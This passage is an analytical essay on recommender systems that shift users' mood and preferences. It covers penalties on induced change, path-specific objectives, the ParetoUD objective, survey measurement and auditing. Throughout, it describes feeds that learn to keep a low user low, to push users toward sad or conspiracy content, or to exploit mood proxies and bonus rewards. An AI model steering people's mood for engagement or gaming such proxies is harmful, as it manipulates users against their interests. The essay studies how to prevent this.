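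Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the idea, and the formula has gaps. It compares averages, so it could show no influence from a policy that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the baseline at step t, not how fast she got there.

Their proposal is more flexible about the baseline. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's preferences are already on a harmful path, as in addiction. Under that baseline, a recommender that helped the person off that path would be using up its budget for preference shifts.

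Some people want a recommender to change their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that systems should learn what users want their own preferences to become, because users often consent to the change. Someone who asks a music app to help her learn to enjoy opera wants such a change, but if the app succeeded, both safe standards in the 2022 method would count her new taste against it.

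## Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the change

A penalty reduces the reward a recommender gets for changing its users, but the incentive to change them remains. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove that incentive. They reward the system for engagement it earns by serving people well, but not for engagement it gains by changing them. The system may still change people by accident, so the method's safety depends on how harmless those accidental changes are.

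### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to deliberately push it into a bad state. Political beliefs are one example. Engineers have no agreed ranking of beliefs to build into a feed, and building one in might be unethical anyway. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers can't describe it well enough to trust the result.

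Mood fits this definition less neatly because most people would rather not feel low, which makes moods easier to rank than beliefs. But a feed rewarded for users' cheerfulness might show jokes to someone whose father has just died, and a platform can't observe mood well enough to reward the right one. Mood also seems fairly easy to influence, at least for a few minutes, since experiments have made people sadder by changing the posts they saw.

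### Holding mood at its default

The method scores each action as though the delicate state had followed a default course:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here a is the action, U is the total reward, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state Z would have taken after some default action ā. The calculation also assumes a policy for the system's later choices. This is a *path-specific objective* because it counts the action's effects on reward except those along causal paths through Z.

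In the three-video example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 105.5 for three sad videos and 81.3 for three cooking videos. The sad videos produce more reward because the first one lowers the user's mood, and she then watches the next two for longer.

If the default is a cooking video, she stays in her ordinary mood. Under the path-specific score, each sad video counts only for the 20 seconds she would have watched in that mood, so three of them score 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2. Cooking videos still score higher, at 81.3. If the feed did show her the sad videos, she would watch the second and third for 50 seconds each, but the extra 30 seconds of each wouldn't count.

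Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. Engineers can simulate the state under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how it normally changes, or freeze it at its present value. Freezing works best for things that change little, so it suits mood poorly. It would treat someone who opened the app feeling low as if she would stay low all evening.

### What experiments can't measure

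A company generally can't measure these scores by experiment beyond a single step. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) explain why in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using a simplified model of the AIDS drug AZT. In the model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. No trial can show this, because the researchers would have to observe the same patient both with the pneumonia AZT causes, to count the pneumonia's direct effect on survival, and without it, to know which antibiotics she would have taken.

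The same question about painkillers has an answer. AZT also causes headaches, but in the model these affect survival only through the painkillers people take for them. In general, when no hidden common causes are present, experiments fail to identify a path-specific effect exactly when some variable meets two conditions. The action affects it by a counted path, and it affects the outcome by both a counted path and a blocked one. (Farquhar and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, though their example is right.)

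In a feed, the user's viewing record is on both an allowed path and a blocked one. On the allowed path, today's video changes the record, which affects later watch time by improving the match between her interests and her recommendations. On the blocked path, the changed record determines which videos she sees next, and those affect her mood. The score therefore needs the record as it would be after the sad video for the allowed path, and as it would be after the default video for the blocked path.

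This conflict doesn't arise when there is only one step. Researchers could measure what mood a default video leaves people in, measure separately how people in that mood respond to each option, and combine the results. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* by Armstrong and Gorman (2021) considers a related shortcut, training the prediction model on people who have each seen only one post. The commenter thinks this would work but leave very little data to learn from.

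A simulator avoids the problem because engineers can run the same simulated user twice, with the same random events, and change only the video. The scores can be no more accurate than the simulator's model of mood.

### An ice cream and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and plans as if he will stay there whatever it does. It takes the long way because the short way looks blocked.

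A clumsy version of the path-specific agent acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake. Once the person was in the river, this version took the short way, and its average score rose to 1.43 points. With a penalty of 11 points for each push, which was not part of the agents' training, the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the clumsy version 0.9.

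Farquhar and colleagues regard this adaptability as usually desirable, but it is less welcome in a feed. Suppose the three-video example is changed so that a cooking video restores the user's ordinary mood, and she arrives low. She would watch a sad video for 50 seconds and a cooking video for 30, so the feed shows the sad one. She is still low when it chooses again, so it makes the same choice. The feed keeps her low all evening, even though it never gets credit for doing so. Engineers could prevent this by running the default course from the start of the session instead of from her current mood. The feed would then show a cooking video second.

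The other experiment reused the simulated news feed of Krueger and colleagues, in which an outer loop keeps the best of 20 copies of a recommender. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. Each copy still learned from real clicks. The only change was to the outer loop, which scored each copy as if users' interests had followed a default course.

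The experiments compared three defaults, which were interests frozen at the start, interests after random recommendations, and a rule that slowly increased each user's interest in their favourite topic. Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three slowed the drift in interests, and the random-recommendation default slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

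The simulated users' interests still drifted, because these users grow fonder of whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed their interests, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased.

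### Is mood stable enough?

For these reasons the method needs a third condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. A state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when handled clumsily or roughly. Removing the incentive protects such a state but does little for one that is easily damaged by accident.

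One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides.

Mood is arguably somewhat stable too, because it tends to recover by itself and feeds have small average effects on it in experiments. If a feed's accidental effects on mood go in both directions, many should cancel out.

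The effects on mood may not cancel out for someone who is already low. If she watches sad videos for longer, and they also lower her mood, a feed optimized only for her next minute of attention will keep pushing her mood down. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize him. Armstrong and Gorman warn that when the protected state is statistically linked to the reward, a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that state.

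Even without an incentive, the feed in the minimal mood model can triple the user's resting lowness, and whether mood is stable depends on the loop gain. Mood could therefore be stable in most people but unstable in those who recover slowly or whose feeds respond strongly. The average effects measured so far can't rule this out. Relying on the method would be risky for the users who most need protection.

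Ignoring effects that run through mood also removes a useful incentive. In the earlier retention example, keeping a user's mood low reduced her expected lifetime use because it made her more likely to leave, so a recommender that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to avoid it. A path-specific objective that holds mood at its default removes that reason along with the harmful incentives, because it no longer counts departures caused by low mood against the feed.

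### Whose judgment counts

Choosing a default also means choosing which version of the user should judge the feed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that make this choice differently. They group the path-specific method with the objectives that use the self a person would have become without the system.

The same user shows how the objectives differ. This example treats her watch time as her judgment of a video, which is a generous assumption, and ignores discounting. A sad video leaves her in a low mood, a cooking video returns her to her usual mood, and showing cooking videos counts as inaction. The table lists the best three videos under each objective.

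| Whose judgment counts | Objective | If she arrives low | If she arrives in her ordinary mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her current self | Real-time reward | Three sad | Three sad |
| Her current self, for the next video only | Myopic reward | Three sad | Three cooking |
| Her current self, if her mood follows its natural course | Constrained real-time reward | Three cooking | Three cooking |
| Her final self | Final reward | Three sad | Three sad |
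| Her initial self | Initial reward | Three sad | Three cooking |
| The self she would have been without the feed | Natural shifts reward | One sad, two cooking | Three cooking |
| One self that the designers choose | Privileged reward | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| All her selves | ParetoUD | Three cooking | Three cooking |

A recommender that maximizes real-time reward, the usual objective when recommenders use reinforcement learning, lowers the user's mood when she arrives feeling fine. So does one that maximizes final reward, which values every video by her preferences at the end. The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight, but here the feed has changed the preferences she judges with. After three sad videos her mood is low and she values each of them at 50, for a total of 150.

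Optimizing for initial reward or myopic reward never lowers an ordinary mood, but it keeps a low mood low. The effect is more persistent with initial reward. If a phone call cheered a user up halfway through the session, a myopic feed would switch to cooking videos, while a feed that used her initial preferences would go back to sad ones and make her low again.

Natural shifts reward does fairly well here, with one unnecessary sad video, but only because her mood would have lifted anyway. If her mood would have stayed low all evening without the feed, the feed shows her three sad videos.

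This objective can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek who longs to be a poet although he would hate the life. Without an AI assistant, he would never try it and would keep longing to. An assistant that judges by the preferences he would have had without it urges him to become a poet and remain one, even though he then rates each step of that life at −10. Optimizing initial reward has the same result.

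With privileged reward, the result depends on which self the designers choose. They would probably choose her ordinary self, and the feed would show her cooking videos. They would then overrule what she wants whenever she is low, including when she has good reason to be sad and wants a film that suits her mood.

### When every self has a veto

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD choose cooking videos in both cases, which is a good result only if inaction is good for her. Suppose her low mood wouldn't lift by itself, and the app could suggest ringing a friend. She would hate the suggestion while she was low, but it would cheer her up and then she would be glad of it.

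Diana, the reluctant user of the AI personal trainer, is in the same position. Real-time reward and final reward get her to exercise, as does privileged reward if the designers choose her energized self. The other five objectives leave her reluctant. Real-time reward and final reward also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his example has the same mathematical structure as hers.

ParetoUD is the authors' own attempt at a way out. It rests on a property they call *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the total value of policy π as judged by the self θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

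EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every self θ that the person could become.

ParetoUD considers only policies that every possible self would find at least as good as having no system. It picks one of these policies such that switching to another of them could not make one self better off without making a different self worse off.

This rules out the sad videos, since her ordinary self would value them at 20 each instead of 30. It also rules out the suggestion to ring a friend, because her low self objects. Doing nothing always passes, and in many settings it is the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people in those settings should ask whether to build the system at all.

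ParetoUD does allow some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but every self agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Similarly, if the low user would watch a video of a rescued dog for 35 seconds in either mood, both her selves would prefer it to a cooking video. ParetoUD would let the feed show it even if it cheered her up. Constrained real-time reward would forbid it in that case, because her mood would no longer be following its natural course.

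## What a penalty on induced mood change would require

To apply ParetoUD, engineers would have to know how every self a user could become would judge a feed. A penalty on mood needs only one comparison, between people's mood under a feed and their mood without its influence. For a whole ranking policy π, it could take this form:

score(π) = E(π) − λ × max(0, L(π) − L(ref))

E is engagement, L is users' average lowness (how far their mood is below its usual level), and ref is a reference feed. The weight λ sets how much engagement a company would give up to avoid a given fall in mood.

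To use the formula, a company needs a way to measure mood, a reference feed, a rule on whether improvements count as well as declines, enough people to detect a small difference, and a value of λ that outsiders can check. No platform seems to have published such a penalty, but companies and researchers have tried several of its parts.

### Asking people, or guessing from what they do

The 2022 penalty on preference shifts relies on preferences inferred from what people choose. Choices alone can't distinguish a low mood from a taste for sad videos, so a penalty on induced mood change would at some point require asking users how they feel.

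Suitable questions for measuring mood exist. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. It covers the right length of time for mood, but it is slow. They also asked people in their feeds whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. This question is quicker, but it drew only 2,297 answers over the whole study and covers only feelings that people blame on the platform.

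Platforms already use surveys to rank posts, but they ask users about the post rather than about themselves. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop at which five of seven platforms said they used surveys about individual items. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2. At that correlation, posts with predicted ratings one standard deviation above average get real ratings only about 0.2 standard deviations above average.

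Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days. In a week-long test on real users, a ranking model trained on these answers raised the satisfaction measure by 0.5% to 0.9% and watch time by about 0.5%, and Kuaishou adopted it.

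Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system that surveys viewers on how well a video matches their interests. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Kuaishou and Meta both tested their systems on people, and both systems seem to work better than ranking by watch time alone. But a user in a low mood could truthfully answer that a video about loneliness satisfied her and matched her interests. Both companies also relied on engagement. Kuaishou's engineers checked their survey by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual, and Meta predicts survey answers partly from its main model's predictions of what users will do. A mood model built the same way could wrongly classify absorbed users as happy.

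Recommenders designed around feelings rarely try to prevent harm. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* covers 207 papers but lists only seven under mood, and the systems it describes mostly match items to a mood. One suggests recipes for a mood that users set with sliders, and another gives online learners easier material when their mood is negative. Some have reached real users, including Deezer's playlists and MoodPlay, a music browser whose designers compared four versions of its interface in an experiment. In the minimal mood model, matching sad content to low mood increases g, the strength of the feed's response, which could worsen a spiral.

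A behavioural proxy is appealing because a platform can collect it from every user without asking them anything. Its random error matters less than it seems, since the platform can average over millions of people. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.2 with mood, and a feed affects the proxy only through mood. A change of 0.02 standard deviations in mood would then change the proxy by 0.004 standard deviations, which a test with about a million people in each group could usually detect.

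The larger problem is that a feed can change the proxy without changing mood. If the proxy for low mood is late-night scrolling, a feed can improve its score by showing shorter videos at 2 a.m. The proxy was a fair guide to mood under the old feed, but it stops being reliable when a system optimizes for it, so a company would have to check it against fresh survey answers for each new version of the feed.

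### Compared with which mood?

In the minimal model, a user's lowness falls by 30% each day, and a wholly sad feed adds 0.2 a day. A user who starts at 0.5 would be at 0.35 the next day if she saw no sad videos. If 75% of her feed were sad, it would add 0.15, cancelling her recovery and keeping her at 0.5.

If the penalty measures change from the user's initial mood, the feed that keeps her at 0.5 incurs no penalty. A rule that penalizes changes in either direction would also penalize the other feed for her recovery to 0.35.

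The natural course of her mood is a better baseline, but it can be too lenient. Take the user whose stressful job adds 0.03 to her lowness every day. She settles at 0.167 with a reference feed that is always 10% sad, but would settle at 0.10 with no sad videos. A feed that lets her sink to 0.167 incurs no penalty, because she would have sunk that far with the reference feed, even though removing the sad videos would have made the fall two-fifths smaller.

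One could instead compare her mood with its ordinary level, 0. Then even the feed with no sad videos would incur a penalty of 0.10 because of a problem at her workplace. The company could reduce that penalty by cheering her up, or by making the app less appealing to people with stressful jobs.

The natural course is probably the most defensible of the three, provided the reference feed is a good one. If a company used its present feed as the reference, the penalty would not count any harm that feed already does. In the minimal model with g = 1, the present feed holds a user at 0.20, while a feed that ignored her mood would leave her at 0.067. A new feed that also held her at 0.20 would receive no penalty.

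### All change, or only decline

A company could penalize every departure from the baseline by replacing max(0, L(π) − L(ref)) with the absolute difference, |L(π) − L(ref)|. This would penalize a feed that keeps people elated so that they scroll for longer. But it would also penalize the feed that held the stressed user at 0.10 instead of 0.167. For a feed suspected of making people sadder, penalizing only decline seems better, though it leaves the elating feed unpenalized.

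A penalty that counts only declines in mood is biased by noise in the estimate of a feed's effect, because it ignores errors that look like improvements. Even if a feed has no effect, the average penalty is 0.4 times the standard error of the estimate. This is negligible with tens of thousands of people in each group. But for a single user whose effect is uncertain by one standard deviation, the average false penalty would be 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than most measured effects.

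Either rule can miss harm that averages out. If a feed raises half its users' moods by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers the other half's by 0.1, the average change is zero and so is the penalty. The company can catch more of this harm by grouping people before the experiment, for example by how low their mood is, and applying the penalty to each group separately.

### 39,000 people in each group

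Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A useful penalty would therefore have to register effects of perhaps 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs this many people in each of two groups:

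n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| What the experiment must detect | Effect in the answers | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A shift of 0.05 in everyone's mood | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| A shift of 0.02 in everyone's mood | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| The same shift, when half the variation in answers is error | 0.014 | 78,000 |

Surveying people both before and after the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier mood explains half the variation in later mood, that number falls by half.

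The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows how hard it is to detect small effects on well-being from outside a platform. Its pooled estimate for well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019. A study with that precision would usually detect an effect of 0.053 standard deviations but not one of 0.02, which would have required about seven times as many people. Stray and colleagues had to contact over 250,000 people to get 9,386 participants, spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and report that they more or less saturated the market research industry for a few weeks.

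A large platform could survey enough people. If 2% answer, it would have to ask about two million people in each group, and Meta's test of its survey model was larger than that. Correcting for who answers is harder. Meta weights its survey responses to account for people who don't reply, but weighting works only for differences the company can observe. If people stop answering surveys when they feel low, the remaining answers will make every feed look better for users' mood than it is.

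The same arithmetic rules out a penalty based on each user's measured response. Suppose one person answered a mood question every day, and the app switched her at random between two feeds. Detecting an effect equal to 0.02 of her day-to-day variation in mood would take 39,000 days on each feed, or more than 200 years in total. An effect of 0.5 would take 63 days on each, so the method might work for a very sensitive user willing to answer daily for four months. Even then, one day's feed could still affect her mood the next day, which would make the feeds harder to compare.

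A penalty on a whole policy is therefore more feasible, but it gives engineers much less information. They can learn from it that one version of the feed lowers mood more than another, but not which videos are responsible. Because a ranker has to score individual videos, they would need to predict each video's effect on mood, which brings back the proxy and its errors.

### Why rewarding good moods also rewards steering

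Rewarding a feed for making people happier, instead of penalising induced mood change, would usually create an influence incentive. If mood is part of the reward and the feed can affect it, the best policy will usually be one that changes the user. The same would be true if the reward favoured low mood. Raising mood is a kinder aim, but the system may still do it by means the user would reject, such as hiding a friend's bad news.

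The details of the reward can make this worse. Jain and colleagues built an emotion-aware recommender, tested only on simulated users, in which reinforcement learning takes over after a user has spent at least three days in a negative or neutral state. The reward includes a fixed bonus each time the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one, but no penalty when the user falls back.

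Counting only the bonus for improved mood, the system gets five bonuses from a user who alternates between stressed and neutral for ten days, but only one from a user who becomes happy and stays happy, after which the ordinary recommender takes over again. Jain and colleagues don't report that their system learned to produce such swings. A designer could remove the advantage by deducting as much for each fall in mood as the system gets for each rise. Ignoring discounting, the total would then depend only on where the user's mood started and ended.

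The paper's results don't settle how well the bonus works. In the main comparison, the system cut negative days from 5.22 to 2.14 out of 30, while engagement fell by 2.25%. In a second test, users had 14.98 negative days with the full system and 15.45 without the emotion bonus. The paper doesn't explain the gap between 2.14 and 14.98. The emotion classifier's 98.3% accuracy isn't reassuring either, because it measures agreement with labels that the researchers derived from engagement.

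A penalty on decline alone creates less of this incentive, because lifting mood above the baseline doesn't reduce the penalty. But if the penalty is based on average mood, improvements in some users can still offset declines in others. Suppose a profitable feed lowers mood by 0.5 standard deviations in one user in twenty. Raising everyone else's mood by 0.026 standard deviations brings the average change back to zero, and the penalty disappears. Separate penalties for vulnerable groups would make this harder.

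The average mood of a feed's users could also rise because the unhappiest ones leave. If 800 people rate their mood 7 out of 10 and 200 rate it 3, the average is 6.2. If half the unhappy ones leave, the average among the rest rises to about 6.6, though nobody feels any better. To avoid this error, the company would have to keep surveying everyone it had assigned to a feed, including people who had deleted the app.

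A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its ranker has the best mood score is optimizing for that score, even if no single version is designed to plan changes in users' moods.

### The price, and who checks it

Suppose a new ranking raises engagement by 1% and lowers mood by 0.02 standard deviations. The penalty rejects it if λ exceeds 50% of engagement per standard deviation. λ expresses how much a company or regulator thinks people's moods are worth, so it can't be determined statistically. Even with 39,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.02 runs from about 0.006 to 0.034. With λ at 50%, the penalty could be from 0.3% to 1.7% of engagement.

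Nobody has measured how much engagement a real platform would lose under such a penalty. The 2022 penalty on preference shifts reduced engagement by 14% to 30% in simulation. The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which were not designed to protect mood, changed desktop time on the three platforms by between −3.6% and +0.8%.

Early losses in watch time may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A company that set λ from a three-week test would overestimate how much watch time it would lose by protecting its users.

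The company subject to the penalty also estimates the mood change, and it has many ways to get an estimate that suits it. Survey answers depend on wording, and participants at the workshop said one could try different wordings until an innocuous question supported a controversial change. A company could use the same method to find a mood question whose answers no feed seems to affect.

Picking the best result from many tests also misleads, even when nobody intends it. If a company tests 20 feeds that have no effect on mood, each with 39,000 people and a control group of the same size, the best feed will appear to improve mood by about 0.013 standard deviations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* recommends splitting the data, using one part to choose the best feed and the other to measure its effect.

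The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed outside checks. Its *Better Feeds* (2025) would require platforms to run continuous holdout experiments, in which some users are exempt from design changes for at least 12 months, to publish the aggregate results, and to let an independent party audit them. The version for policymakers outside the US adds that platforms should measure and disclose harm to at-risk populations. The institute also wants platforms to publish the weights in their ranking formulas, which for a mood penalty would include λ.

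These proposals would need two additions to work for mood. First, an auditor would have to see the survey questions that were fixed in advance and a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned. Second, the tests would need another group, with a reference feed that doesn't respond to how long people linger on sad videos, because a holdout group that keeps last year's feed can show only whether the newer feed is worse, not whether last year's feed was already lowering people's moods.
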